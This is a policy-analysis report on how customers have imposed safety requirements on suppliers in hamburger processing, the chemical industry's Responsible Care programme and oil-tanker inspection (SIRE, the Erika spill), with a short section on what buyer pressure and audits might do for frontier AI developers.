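# Buyer-driven safety norms in hazardous industries and what they imply for frontier AI

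## What is a buyer-driven safety norm, and when is it in a customer's interest?

A buyer-driven safety norm is a safety practice that suppliers adopt because their customers make it a condition of purchase. Governments usually set safety rules, but in some hazardous industries customers have demanded more than the law required and refused to buy from suppliers who fell short. Oil companies, for example, check a tanker's condition before they hire it, and fast-food chains test the meat they buy. Some writers on AI policy hope that the large businesses and government agencies that buy from the companies training the most capable AI models can also demand safer conduct.

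A case study by the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service describes how such a norm came about in the American hamburger trade. In 1993 people fell ill after eating undercooked patties at the restaurant chain Jack in the Box. The patties carried E. coli O157:H7, a dangerous strain of a common gut bacterium. The chain suspended all its contracts with patty suppliers and wrote new specifications, which only two companies met. One of them, Texas American Foodservice, developed a testing routine with the chain's help. It sampled incoming beef at least once every 100,000 pounds, tested each 3,000-pound batch at the grinder for O157:H7, and sampled finished patties from every production line through the day. Regulation played little part in this. The agency's researchers found that Texas American often knew more than the regulators and shared its knowledge with them.

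A buyer-driven safety norm consists of a requirement, a check on whether the supplier meets it, and a consequence if the supplier does not. For Jack in the Box, these were the written specification, the testing and the contract. *Private Environmental Governance* (Vandenbergh, 2013) describes private firms as now performing similar functions (standard-setting, monitoring and enforcement) alongside regulators.

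A requirement with no consequence is closer to advice. *The New Wal-Mart Effect* (Vandenbergh, 2007), a study of the environmental conditions that large firms put on their suppliers, reports that the retailer Costco "strongly encourages" suppliers to go beyond local environmental law on hazardous materials and pollution. Ford gave its direct suppliers until 2003 to obtain certification under ISO 14001, an international standard for managing a company's environmental impact, and suppliers that missed the deadline lost the status they needed for future Ford business. Sometimes a buyer doesn't need to state the consequence. Nissan only asked its suppliers for an environmental certificate by March 2005, yet by its own account 95% of them had one by then, and Vandenbergh suspects that the request worked as a requirement.

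Such conditions are common, at least on paper. Vandenbergh found that more than half of 74 large firms in eight sectors imposed environmental requirements on suppliers. He relied on the firms' own disclosures, which are decent evidence that the requirements exist but don't show much about whether anyone checks that suppliers meet them.

### How it differs from law, self-regulation, insurance and boycotts

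After the 1993 outbreak, the US government also acted, declaring E. coli O157:H7 an adulterant in raw ground beef. That law binds every seller, while the Jack in the Box specification bound only companies that wanted to sell to Jack in the Box.

Industry self-regulation means safety rules that competing firms set for themselves, usually through a trade association. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety programme, is an example. The pressure comes from rivals rather than customers, although both can press firms to follow the same standard. For example, the timber industry developed the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, and most of the largest American timber companies require their timber suppliers to follow it, so a supplier complies to keep a customer.

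Insurers also set conditions. An insurer might refuse to cover a warehouse that has no sprinklers, because it pays when the warehouse burns. *Outsourcing Regulation*, a law-review article, argues that insurers are good at collecting the information that safety rules need and could in some areas give firms better incentives than the government does. That claim is contested, and Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that scholars have documented both successes and failures.

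In a consumer boycott, members of the public withhold their money from a firm, or threaten to, without any contract or inspection. A boycott or protest campaign can lead the targeted firm to set a buyer-driven norm for its suppliers. The Rainforest Action Network, an environmental group, held roughly 600 protests against the hardware retailer Home Depot, and the company agreed to buy as much wood as it could find with a certificate from the Forest Stewardship Council, which sets forestry standards. That policy put pressure on the lumber companies.

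### When a buyer asks and when a supplier complies

Customers do not do this out of general goodwill, or not reliably. A buyer has a financial reason to ask for a precaution when:

accident loss the buyer would bear × fall in accident probability > price rise + cost of checking

And a supplier has a reason to comply when:

sales at risk × chance of being caught > cost of compliance

Suppose an accident would cost 100 million in total, and a precaution costing 0.3 million a year would cut its yearly probability from 2% to 1%. The precaution lowers the expected loss by 1 million a year, so it is worth taking for society as a whole. Suppose also that the supplier passes the full cost on in its price and that the buyer can check for free that the precaution is in place. Asking for the precaution is then in the buyer's interest only if the buyer would bear more than 30 million of the loss. A buyer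 who would bear 40 million lowers its expected loss by 0.4 million a year and asks for the precaution, while a buyer who would bear 5 million lowers it by only 0.05 million and does not.

For the buyer with 5 million at stake, the other 95 million falls on the supplier and on third parties. Third-party harm is damage to people who are neither buyer nor supplier, such as the neighbours of a chemical plant. The supplier's own losses lower the price it needs to take the precaution. If the buyer bears 20 million and the supplier 15 million, neither would pay for the precaution alone, but any price rise between 0.15 and 0.2 million leaves both better off. Third parties take no part in that negotiation, so if they bear more than 70 million of the 100, no price rise leaves both the buyer and the supplier better off.

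The cost of inspection can determine whether asking is worthwhile for a buyer. If the inspection costs 0.15 million a year, the buyer with 40 million at stake faces a bill of 0.45 million for a gain of 0.4 million, and stops asking. If it can split the inspection with two other customers of the same supplier, its share drops to 0.05 million and asking is worthwhile again. Shared inspection schemes, in which many buyers use one inspection format and pool the reports, reduce each buyer's costs in this way.

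Suppose a supplier has a contract worth 2 million a year and can save 0.3 million by skipping a precaution the customer wants. If the customer's checks would catch cheating one year in ten, the expected loss is 0.2 million, and the supplier gains by cheating. If they would catch it one year in four, the expected loss is 0.5 million, and the supplier does better to comply. (The checks actually need to catch cheating more often than this calculation implies, because the supplier loses only the profit on those sales, and only if it cannot sell the goods elsewhere.) Buyer leverage is the sales a supplier would lose by refusing, compared with the cost of doing what the customer wants. A higher price does not secure compliance by itself, because a supplier that has already received the extra money still saves 0.3 million by skipping the precaution.

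The hamburger case fits both conditions fairly well. Jack in the Box and its parent company lost about $160 million in the 18 months after the outbreak, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Market Incentives for Food Safety Innovation*. After a very expensive start, Texas American's testing programme cost an estimated $0.001 to $0.01 a pound to run, or $150,000 to $1.5 million a year for the 150 million pounds of beef it processed. Even if the chain had paid the higher figure for all of Texas American's output, the programme would have paid for itself by cutting the yearly chance of another such outbreak by about one percentage point. The supplier had little to save by skimping, because its contracts with the chain covered the cost of quality control. It also moved from week-to-week sales to contracts, and it credited the programme with 25 to 30% of its new sales opportunities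 over three years. The testing cost and sales figures are Texas American's own estimates, as is its belief that the programme cut the risk from its product by 80%.

Restaurants made these demands, but most American grocery stores, which sell the same meat, did not. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Savvy Buyers Spur Food Safety Innovations in Meat Processing* attributes the difference to who gets blamed when customers fall ill. A shopper who gets sick one to five days after eating ground beef cannot be certain that the beef was the cause, and investigators struggle to trace it because stores and processors mix meat from many sources. A restaurant chain cooks the meal itself and sells it under its own name, so the lawsuits and bad publicity fall directly on it. The diners were third parties to the contract for patties, but liability and reputation turned harm to them into a loss for the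 buyer. The paper acknowledges that this explanation is incomplete, since supermarkets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe did take charge of their suppliers' safety, and nobody could say why American ones found it less attractive.

### Why buyers need audits and certificates

The argument so far assumes that the buyer can find out whether the supplier took the precaution, but the buyer usually cannot tell by looking at the product. Economists sort goods by when a customer can judge their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of a search good, which shoppers can inspect before they pay, and wine as an experience good, whose quality they discover by drinking it. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality the customer often cannot verify even after consuming them (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer,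 2020).

Safety is mostly a credence quality, one that customers can't easily judge even after buying, because careless suppliers usually avoid accidents. In the worked example, a supplier that takes the precaution has a 90% chance of going ten years without an accident, compared with 82% for one that skips it. A customer therefore learns very little from a clean ten-year record about whether a supplier takes the precaution, and has to examine how the supplier works.

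A buyer can use vetting, audits or certification to assess suppliers. Vetting is a buyer's check of a particular supplier, ship or aircraft before hiring it. An audit is an inspection against a stated list of requirements. According to ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this work, someone must define those requirements before the audit starts so that the auditor knows what evidence to collect. Certification is a statement by an outside body that a supplier meets a published standard.

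Checks are also named for who carries them out. A first-party check is done by the supplier itself. A second-party check is done by the purchaser, as when General Electric sends its own employees to audit its suppliers, or by an auditing firm the purchaser hires. A third-party check is done by a body that is independent of the supplier and has no interest in using the product. (In "third-party harm", by contrast, the third parties are the victims.) StandardsPortal's *Conformity Assessment Approaches* defines certification as always third-party. Certification appeals to buyers because it can save them money: one certificate can serve twenty customers who would otherwise each pay to send an auditor to the same factory for much the same visit.

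A certificate's reliability depends on the steps behind it. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, lists them in order: someone collects evidence through a test, an inspection or an audit, someone decides whether the evidence meets the requirement, someone issues the statement, and in some schemes someone keeps checking afterwards. A biased or incompetent assessor makes the result unreliable, and so does a standard that covers the wrong thing. In the primer's example, if the aim is confidence in a coffee pot's electrical safety, a standard that covers the cord but not the heating element does not provide it, however carefully the laboratory tests the cord.

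Even a good audit may show only that a precaution is in place, not whether it works. Frigoscandia Equipment tested its steam system for killing bacteria on beef at length before selling it, but some meat companies still doubted that it would work reliably in different plants.

### Why the comparison with frontier AI

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They mostly sell access to these models, through subscriptions to assistants and coding tools and through metered use by firms that build the models into their own products. They also train, test and run models internally, before or apart from any sale, and a customer's contract may not cover this use at all. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) makes the hopeful case that procurement, auditing, insurance and investors' due diligence can reduce AI risk and help the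 industry grow. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) is more guarded. It holds that markets can help bring about audits of developers, but it treats legal mandates as a hedge in case market pressure proves too weak, for instance because prices leave out harm to outsiders. It also describes demand from business customers as uncertain. The buyer's condition gives some support to that worry. Severe AI risk, meaning mass harm or loss of control from an AI system, would fall mostly on third parties, so the typical business customer is probably closer to the buyer with 5 million at stake than to the one with 40 million. A company also cannot lose more than it owns. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when its assets cannot cover what it owes for harm, and Trout counts this problem among the distortions that bear on whether insurance reduces harm. The same limit affects buyers, because past a certain size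 of catastrophe a customer's own loss stops growing with the damage, and so does its reason to demand safety.

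## Did customers drive Responsible Care, and did it make chemical plants safer?

Chemical executives started Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary safety programme, because they feared public hostility and new regulation. The programme's history gives little support to its reputation as a case where customers pushed suppliers to work more safely. For years, American members who neglected it risked very little. Comparisons of American members' plants with those of non-members suggest that the programme did not cut pollution in its first decade but may have cut accidents.

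### Who pressed for it

In the early 1980s Dow Canada surveyed public opinion around its plants. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop (2004) report in *Responsible Care* that people who lived within six kilometres had views about Dow itself, while people further away judged it by the reputation of the whole chemical industry. That reputation was getting worse after a series of widely covered accidents, beginning with one at a chemical factory in Seveso, Italy, in 1976. In December 1984 a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. A careful company could do little to improve its image alone, because most of the public did not distinguish it from careless ones.

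The Canadian Chemical Producers' Association wrote a one-page statement of good intentions in 1979. Signing was voluntary, and by 1983 only about a dozen members had signed. Some others held back because their lawyers feared that a judge would use the statement as the standard of care after an accident. Bhopal and a poll showing wide public distrust led the association to make the commitment a condition of membership, and Responsible Care formally began in 1985.

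The executives wanted above all to head off regulation. The Canadian government was about to reform its law on toxic substances, and the executives had watched rules multiply in the United States. They also worried that people would no longer want to work in the chemical industry. Moffet and colleagues write that the industry was not concerned about consumer boycotts. They find it puzzling that such a strong programme came from an industry that doesn't sell to the public, and they give most of the credit to a few chief executives and to the association's president, Jean Bélanger, a former civil servant.

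The American industry followed for similar reasons. Its trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched its own version in 1988, which its members ratified in October 1989. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%.

*Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) measured how an accident at one firm affected the share prices of others. The study covered 735 listed firms with chemical operations and 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that killed or injured employees. It compared each firm's share price with its expected path over the five days after an accident at another firm. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3% of their market value. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, it cost them about 1.1%, roughly the average loss over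 the whole period for the firm that had the accident. After 1989, the effect on other firms was negligible.

The relief came when the accident happened at a member's plant, and it helped non-members as much as members. Barnett and King think openness explains it. Members ran thousands of plant tours and coordinated information after accidents, so investors learned less from each new accident. Another change around 1990 could also be responsible, although Barnett and King checked whether the memory of Bhopal had faded and found no significant sign of it. If openness is the explanation, the industry could gain much of the financial benefit whether or not its plants became safer.

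Barnett and King list weaker demand from customers and tighter regulation among the possible reasons for a falling share price, and share price data can't distinguish between the two. But the people they quote from the time talk about the public and about insurers, who became reluctant after Bhopal to cover almost anything involving chemicals.

Customers mostly stayed out of Responsible Care, perhaps because they had little at stake in plant safety. If a solvent plant explodes, the company that buys the solvent loses some deliveries, while the workers and neighbours bear most of the harm. The solvent also looks the same whether or not the plant is run carefully. And a solvent buyer usually lacks the exposure that Jack in the Box had from selling hamburgers under its own name.

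Moffet and colleagues suggest that customers may learn something about the quality of a company's operations from its membership in Responsible Care, which is a weaker claim than that customers required membership. They also describe sellers putting pressure on customers. A researcher who interviewed people at three Canadian chemical companies reported that the companies had grudgingly accepted losing sales to customers who did not meet Responsible Care standards.

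### What members had to do

The Canadian programme has six codes of practice with 152 elements, which cover a chemical's life from research to waste disposal. A company that joins has three years to put them all in place. The American programme started with ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. Some concern the plant, including process safety and pollution prevention, and others concern neighbours, suppliers and customers.

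The American codes specified practices but let firms set their own goals. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a firm could meet this requirement by phasing out a solvent or by using less paper in its offices.

Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association's stated policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not expelled any when King and Lenox wrote. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law partly explains the weak enforcement, since it often restricts how far rival firms can punish one another under a joint agreement.

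The associations relied on embarrassment instead. In Canada the chief executives met every quarter to compare progress, and an association executive thought having to admit failure to one's peers was a severe enough consequence. The Canadian association did ask one member to leave, though, for neglecting public outreach. Large companies also taught smaller ones how to control emissions, despite some unease about helping competitors.

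Compared with a buyer-driven norm, the early American programme set a vague requirement, let members check their own compliance and did almost nothing to those that fell short. King and Lenox feared that firms would use membership as a smokescreen, because a badly run member would look much like a well-run one. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) report in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* that the Public Interest Research Group, an American campaign organisation, called 192 facilities belonging to members in 1992 with nine questions about policies that the programme obliged them to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those, about 19 facilities, answered every question. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to share the information.

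Outside checks began earlier in Canada than in the United States. From 1994, a team made up of industry experts, a member of the programme's independent advisory panel and a local resident reviewed each Canadian company. The American association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996, but these did not look for breaches of regulations. In 2002 the association decided to require certification by an independent body, and the rule took effect in 2005. Members had until the end of 2007 to obtain a first certificate and must renew it every three years.

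### Did members pollute less?

Canadian members cut their total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, by 63% between 1992 and 1999 while their output grew. Moffet and colleagues do not credit all of this to Responsible Care, because the government had also introduced mandatory emissions reporting and legal limits on some substances. Isolating the programme's effect requires comparing members with non-members.

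Firms choose whether to join Responsible Care, so a simple comparison of members with non-members mixes the effect of the programme with the kind of firm that joins. A dirty firm might join to deflect scrutiny or get advice, while a clean firm might join because the codes add nothing to its costs.

King and Lenox studied 3,606 American chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions that plants must report to the US Environmental Protection Agency. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Responsible Care members were dirtier than similar firms when the programme began. They were also larger and better known, which fits the idea that firms with more reputation to lose are keener to join.

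Members then improved more slowly than non-members, falling behind by 0.045 a year on the researchers' scale, about a tenth of the normal spread in yearly changes. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, but after 1990 the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and only about 2 among members.

Because firms chose whether to join, King and Lenox also compared each firm with itself over time, which removes the effect of any lasting differences between firms. The gap between members and non-members was then no longer statistically significant. This test is weak because it relies on firms that joined or left after 1990, and membership grew only from 130 firms to 160. King and Lenox also warn that members may have looked dirtier only because they reported their emissions more fully. Their data show no sign that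 the programme helped and only weak evidence that it hurt.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt more directly with the problem that firms choose whether to join. They followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and used instrumental variables, which are factors that affect a plant's pollution only by affecting whether its firm joins. One set consisted of the characteristics of a firm's other plants. For example, if Dow faced local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care would cost it less, because it would have to do some of the work anyway. The pressure in New Jersey would therefore make Dow's Louisiana plant more likely to be in the programme, but it shouldn't directly change what that plant emits.

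They found that members' plants had 15.9% higher toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants of non-members. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the gap equals roughly four years of ordinary progress. The method assumes that a cleaner process at one plant doesn't make it cheaper to clean up the firm's others. That is open to question, since a company can copy a good idea from one site to another, although the researchers tested the assumption statistically.

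The estimated effect also varies with the sample and method. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version of Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's study that covered 2,735 plants, found increases of 7 to 9% in air pollution per employee in several of its tests. The exact figure of 15.9% is therefore somewhat uncertain. But neither version, nor the work of King and Lenox, found that the programme reduced members' pollution on average.

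### Did members have fewer accidents?

Critics of Responsible Care point to the number of accidents at members' sites. U.S. PIRG Education Fund's *Irresponsible Care* counted 25,188 between 1990 and 2003, or about five a day. The count includes everything companies reported to the federal hotline, even oil sheens on water. The report also did not compare members with other firms, so it is very weak evidence on whether the programme prevented accidents.

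Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied how Responsible Care membership affected safety at 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. They counted work accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. They estimate that membership prevented 2.99 of these accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%. A different method gave a lower estimate of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year.

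Before adjustment, members' plants had a higher accident rate than other plants, at 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12, according to *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides on the study. Members tend to be larger firms in dirtier lines of chemistry, so their plants are probably more dangerous to begin with. The finding that the programme helped depends on how well the researchers adjusted for this difference.

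The higher estimate uses an instrumental variable, the share of a firm's emissions that the law classes as hazardous air pollutants. Firms with a high share must install expensive controls anyway, so the programme's pollution code costs them little more, and they may as well join for the good publicity. The researchers argue that filtering or burning off gases doesn't prevent falls or explosions, so the share should affect accidents only by making firms more likely to join. A sceptic could answer that a firm with a high share probably handles more dangerous materials. The researchers try to account for this by adjusting for how polluting each plant and its line of business are.

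Some details of the higher estimate are hard to believe. The model implies that members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 a year without the programme, nearly four times the rate non-members actually had. It also implies a reduction of 5.75 per 100 plants in accidents that involved chemical leaks, fires and explosions or broke safety rules related to the codes, which is more than the estimated reduction in all accidents. The researchers estimated the two reductions separately, and both have wide margins of error. Each is statistically significant only at the loosest of the usual thresholds, and the estimated fall in fatal accidents is not significant at any of them.

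The lower estimate comes from matching members' plants with non-members' plants that look similar in the data. This method probably understates the benefit if members' plants are riskier in ways the data don't record. If the programme reduced members' accident rate by 0.66, to the actual 1.59, it prevented about 30% of their accidents. The researchers estimate that even this smaller effect avoids $180 million in losses a year. A moderate reduction seems more believable than 69%, but the programme may not have reduced accidents at all.

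### Why the results for pollution and accidents can differ

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the difference to what each improvement costs a company and what the company gains from it. An accident damages the company's own plant and raises its insurance and legal costs. Managers can often make accidents less likely by paying more attention to safety, and workers have a strong incentive to cooperate. To cut pollution, a company usually has to spend money on redesigning a process or treating waste, and it may gain nothing because the law did not limit several of the reported pollutants.

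This fits the supplier's side of the buyer's condition. A firm bears much of the loss from an ordinary accident, so a reminder from peers can be enough to make it take a cheap precaution. Pollution mostly harms third parties, and the programme's weak enforcement mattered more there. The accident figures don't show whether a disaster like Bhopal is closer to an ordinary accident or to pollution. Such disasters are too rare to appear in fourteen years of American data, and most of their victims live outside the plant.

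### Did outside certification help?

*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) tested the effect of the 2005 rule using data on 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010. It compared the change in accident rates at members' plants after the rule with the change at other plants over the same years, which removes lasting differences between the two groups. It also accounted for the choice to join, and found no significant effect on accidents in any version of its statistical model.

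That finding is only weak evidence against certification. In the 2014 working paper, which used a larger sample of 1,460 facilities, members had only 55 accidents in sixteen years. The estimated effect of certification was an increase of 0.09 accidents per 100 plants a year, with a standard error of 0.27. That result is compatible with a true fall of 0.4, which would have roughly halved the members' rate of 0.81. The researchers also treated every member as certified from 2005, although some may not have obtained a certificate until 2007.

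Li and colleagues repeated the earlier comparison of members and non-members for 1995 to 2010 and found that membership no longer had a significant effect on accidents. Their explanation is that either the benefit was limited to the first years or other companies had caught up. If safety precautions are cheap and in a firm's own interest, an auditor adds little. They also cite Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, who found that members' emissions fell relative to those of other plants after certification began. Together these results suggest that outside checks help most where a company has little reason of its own to act.

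King and Lenox had predicted something similar. They argued that a programme like this needs informed outsiders who can inspect members and penalise them. Their example was the American nuclear industry, where an association of plant operators inspects its members and the government regulator can shut down a plant that ignores the association. Their list of suitable outsiders included regulators, independent certifiers, the press and campaign groups, but not customers.

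Customers may have had some influence on which certification members chose. An American member can certify against Responsible Care's own management system or against RC 14001, which combines that system with ISO 14001, the standard Ford required of its suppliers. Li and colleagues note that RC 14001 usually suits members who must hold an ISO 14001 certificate, so some members probably chose it to satisfy a customer. Those customers were asking for ISO 14001, which Moffet and colleagues consider less comprehensive than Responsible Care.

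### Where chemical companies are the buyers

Chemical companies also buy raw materials and transport, and here Responsible Care comes closer to a buyer-driven norm. According to King and Lenox, two of the American codes call on members to audit the environmental performance of their suppliers and customers and to train them where necessary. In Canada, the industry association coordinates a joint evaluation of road hauliers under its transport code.

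A chemical company has more reason to check a haulier than a paint manufacturer has to check a chemical plant, because if a lorry spills the chemical company's acid on a motorway, reporters may well name the company. But it is uncertain how much the public would blame the company. Barnett and King left transport spills out of their study because they could not tell whether the public would blame the haulier, the producer or the retailer.

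A joint evaluation lets customers split the cost of checking a haulier and spares the haulier repeated visits. The haulier also has more to lose, because a bad report reaches all the participating customers at once.

European chemical companies share an inspection scheme of this kind for hauliers, the Safety and Quality Assessment for Sustainability (SQAS). Members of Together for Sustainability, a group of chemical companies, similarly share assessments of their suppliers. Chemical companies also inspect the tankers they hire. In all these arrangements, the company asking for the check is a customer and can take its business elsewhere, an option a trade association does not have with its own members.

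The evidence that such checks work is thin. Moffet and colleagues report that Canadian members' transport incidents became markedly fewer and less severe over about a decade. The figures come from the members' own records, without a comparison group, and better lorries or stricter traffic rules could explain some of the fall. The American studies counted emissions and injuries at chemical plants, so they can't show whether hauliers drove more safely or suppliers ran cleaner factories because a chemical company was checking. King and Lenox hoped to study members' influence on their supply chains later.

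## How did oil companies get tanker owners to run safer ships?

Oil companies inspect the tankers they hire and share the reports, so an owner who runs a bad ship can lose many customers at once. Their association, the Oil Companies International Marine Forum (OCIMF), has run this system, called the Ship Inspection Report Programme (SIRE), since 1993. Owners face demands under SIRE that go beyond the law. Its effect on accidents is harder to establish, because the law, ship design and government inspections all changed over the same period.

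### Why oil companies began checking ships

During the 1980s, independent owners took over much of the tanker fleet from oil and chemical companies, which increasingly hired ships for single voyages. Some of these owners had small fleets and little experience, and some cut costs by lowering safety standards, according to Grbić, Čulin and Perković in *SIRE Inspections on Oil Tankers*. After a series of bad spills, the public often blamed the company whose oil was on board. Oil companies began vetting ships to limit their liability and protect their reputations.

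TradeWinds, a shipping newspaper, links SIRE to the Exxon Valdez, a tanker that ran aground in Alaska in 1989 and spilled 11 million gallons of oil. Exxon's own shipping company ran the tanker, so a programme for checking hired ships would not have prevented the accident. But the accident showed other oil companies how much a spill could cost, because Exxon spent billions of dollars on the clean-up and legal settlements.

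The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 makes a ship's owner and operator pay for a spill in American waters even if they were not at fault. The Act caps the amount unless gross negligence or a breach of federal safety rules caused the spill. A company that only owns the oil is mostly exempt, though Congress later made owners liable for oil carried in single-hulled tankers after 2010. In the 1990s, the Act therefore gave an oil company more reason to take care with its own ships than with hired ones. For hired ships, the company's main concerns were its reputation and the risk that a court somewhere would hold it responsible anyway.

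### How an inspection works

An inspection begins when an OCIMF member commissions one and appoints an accredited inspector. According to OCIMF's *Ship Inspection Report programme (SIRE)*, the inspector downloads the ship's details and a standard questionnaire from a central database before boarding. Inspectors are qualified captains or chief engineers with at least two years' experience as senior officers on tankers. In *SIRE Inspections*, a talk about his work as an inspector, Stashower says a visit takes eight to ten hours and covers the ship's documents, bridge, cargo deck and engine room.

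The questionnaire that Grbić and colleagues studied had 282 questions. The inspector answered each one "yes", "no", "not seen" or "not applicable" and had to explain every "no" or "not seen". Before leaving, the inspector discusses the findings with the captain. The ship's operator can then reply in writing to each criticism before other companies see the report. According to OCIMF, its members pay £47 for a copy, and other companies that regularly hire tankers pay £58. Government agencies get the reports free. Ships are expected to be inspected about every six months.

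Each company reads the report, which does not pass or fail the ship, alongside other information, such as the ship's record with government inspectors, and decides for itself whether to hire the ship. Leaving the decision to each company probably also helps the scheme comply with competition law, under which a joint refusal by the oil companies to hire a ship could be illegal. OCIMF has filed the scheme's rules with the European Commission and the US Federal Trade Commission, and for competition reasons it stays out of any dispute over who pays for an inspection.

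Stashower uses electrical insulation to show how the scheme goes beyond the rules. If the insulation on a ship's wiring is damp or worn, current can leak into the steel hull and may start a fire. Engineers measure the insulation's resistance in megohms, and a higher figure means less leakage. Classification societies, which certify that a ship's hull and machinery meet technical rules, typically accept 1 to 2 megohms, but SIRE requires at least 5. An inspector who finds a reading of 3 therefore records a criticism even though the ship is legal. The owner can leave the problem unfixed, but oil companies may then decline to hire the ship.

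Operators often fix what inspectors find. One inspector noticed that some steps on a gangway were upside down, with the non-slip ridges underneath, and the operator corrected them. Another found that a ship lacked equipment for safely filling the space between its two hulls with inert gas, and the operator promised to supply it to its whole fleet. Some operators dispute the finding instead, such as one that rejected a criticism about training on electronic charts because the legal requirement had not yet come into force. A company thinking of hiring the ship can read both the criticism and the reply.

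Much of these reports' influence comes from the shared database. In 2022 inspectors filed 22,766 reports on 9,447 ships, according to OCIMF's *Annual Report 2023* (2023). Users downloaded 31,083 different reports, some of them from earlier inspections, an average of more than five times each. Each additional company that wants a report pays about £50 for it instead of sending its own inspector. A bad report stays available for 12 months to nearly every large company that might hire the ship. An owner that hires out its tanker one voyage at a time must constantly find new customers, so it can quickly lose business after a bad report. American chemical companies that ignored Responsible Care ran no comparable risk in the programme's first decade.

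Sharing reports saves money only if companies trust one another's inspectors. In the early years, some oil companies complained that others' inspections fell short of their own standards, according to MarineLink's *Group Of 41 Oil Majors To Supply Tanker Status Reports* (2000). In response, OCIMF introduced an examination for inspectors and planned to replace older and part-time ones, which would cut their number from 450 to about 300.

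SIRE also covers chemical tankers and gas carriers, and chemical producers such as BASF and INEOS belong to OCIMF. The Chemical Distribution Institute runs a separate inspection system. According to Grbić and colleagues, the tanker industry uses these two systems most. A tanker that carries both fuel and chemicals may have to satisfy both systems.

### Repeated inspections and the 2024 revision

Crews complain that they face too many inspections. Stashower puts the average at 2.62 SIRE inspections per ship a year, though the scheme expects two. Grbić and colleagues report that some oil companies ask for a new inspection even when the existing report is less than six months old. They count 13 kinds of inspection and audit that a tanker undergoes, including those by ports, the country where the ship is registered, its insurer and its own managers. Together these involve checking 1,853 items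 a year, and 383 separate items appear in more than one of the 13. Grbić and colleagues estimate that inspections cost at least $33,600 per tanker.

They worry that the extra work tires crews and that owners may save the money by cutting something more important for safety. Both effects are plausible, but they measured neither. Stashower makes a reasonable case for repeat inspections. He describes an inspection as a spot check in which each inspector looks for different things, so inspectors try not to visit the same ship repeatedly. Earlier inspectors had missed the upside-down gangway steps, for example. OCIMF credits SIRE with reducing the number of repeat inspections, which could be true even if crews still face too many.

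Anyone could also read the old questionnaire in advance, which made it easy to prepare for an inspection. Stashower called the inspection an open-book test. In 2024 OCIMF replaced the questionnaire with SIRE 2.0, in which software picks a different set of questions for each visit from a published library. Questions about the most serious risks come up every time, while others rotate unpredictably. The inspector enters answers on a tablet and can take photographs where the port allows it. The tablet records its location and the time of each answer, so OCIMF can check on the inspector as well as the ship.

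Inspectors now also grade how well crew members do their jobs, from "not as expected" to "exceeds expectation". Older inspections concentrated on equipment and paperwork, although OCIMF's chairman says human error plays a part in almost all accidents at sea. The software does not use a ship's past results, so a good record does not lead to an easier inspection.

The new version gives operators more work before the visit, because they must fill in a questionnaire and upload certificates and photographs. Montenegro and Nylund (2023), in *Navigating the Human Factor*, interviewed crew members, shore staff and industry associations before the launch. Most expected the change to improve safety, but crews and shore staff also worried about the workload and about whether inspectors could judge human behaviour. OCIMF had postponed the launch in 2022 to give the industry more time to prepare.

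### The Erika and the charterer's liability

On 11 December 1999 the hull of the Erika, a 24-year-old tanker, began to fail in a storm in the Bay of Biscay. The ship broke in two and sank off Brittany the next day with 30,884 tonnes of heavy fuel oil on board. About 20,000 tons leaked, according to gCaptain's *More Than a Decade Later, Total Loses Battle Over MV Erika Oil* (2012), and the oil fouled several hundred kilometres of coast. The French oil company Total had vetted the ship and then hired it to carry the cargo.

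Several companies shared responsibility for the ship, according to the judgment of the Cour de cassation (2012), France's highest court for criminal and civil cases. A Maltese company owned it, a Bahamian company found it work, and a third company maintained it and recruited the crew. The Italian classification society RINA certified the ship and inspected it on behalf of Malta, where the owner had registered it. Total had sold the fuel to ENEL, an Italian power company, but still owned it during the voyage.

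The trial court convicted Total of pollution, along with RINA and the men who ran the owning and maintenance companies. The judges stressed that Total had in practice exercised control over how the ship was run. In 2010 the Paris Court of Appeal upheld the convictions and Total's €375,000 fine, finding that the company had been "imprudent" in its vetting (Leblond, 2010, *French court upholds Total liability in Erika oil spill*).

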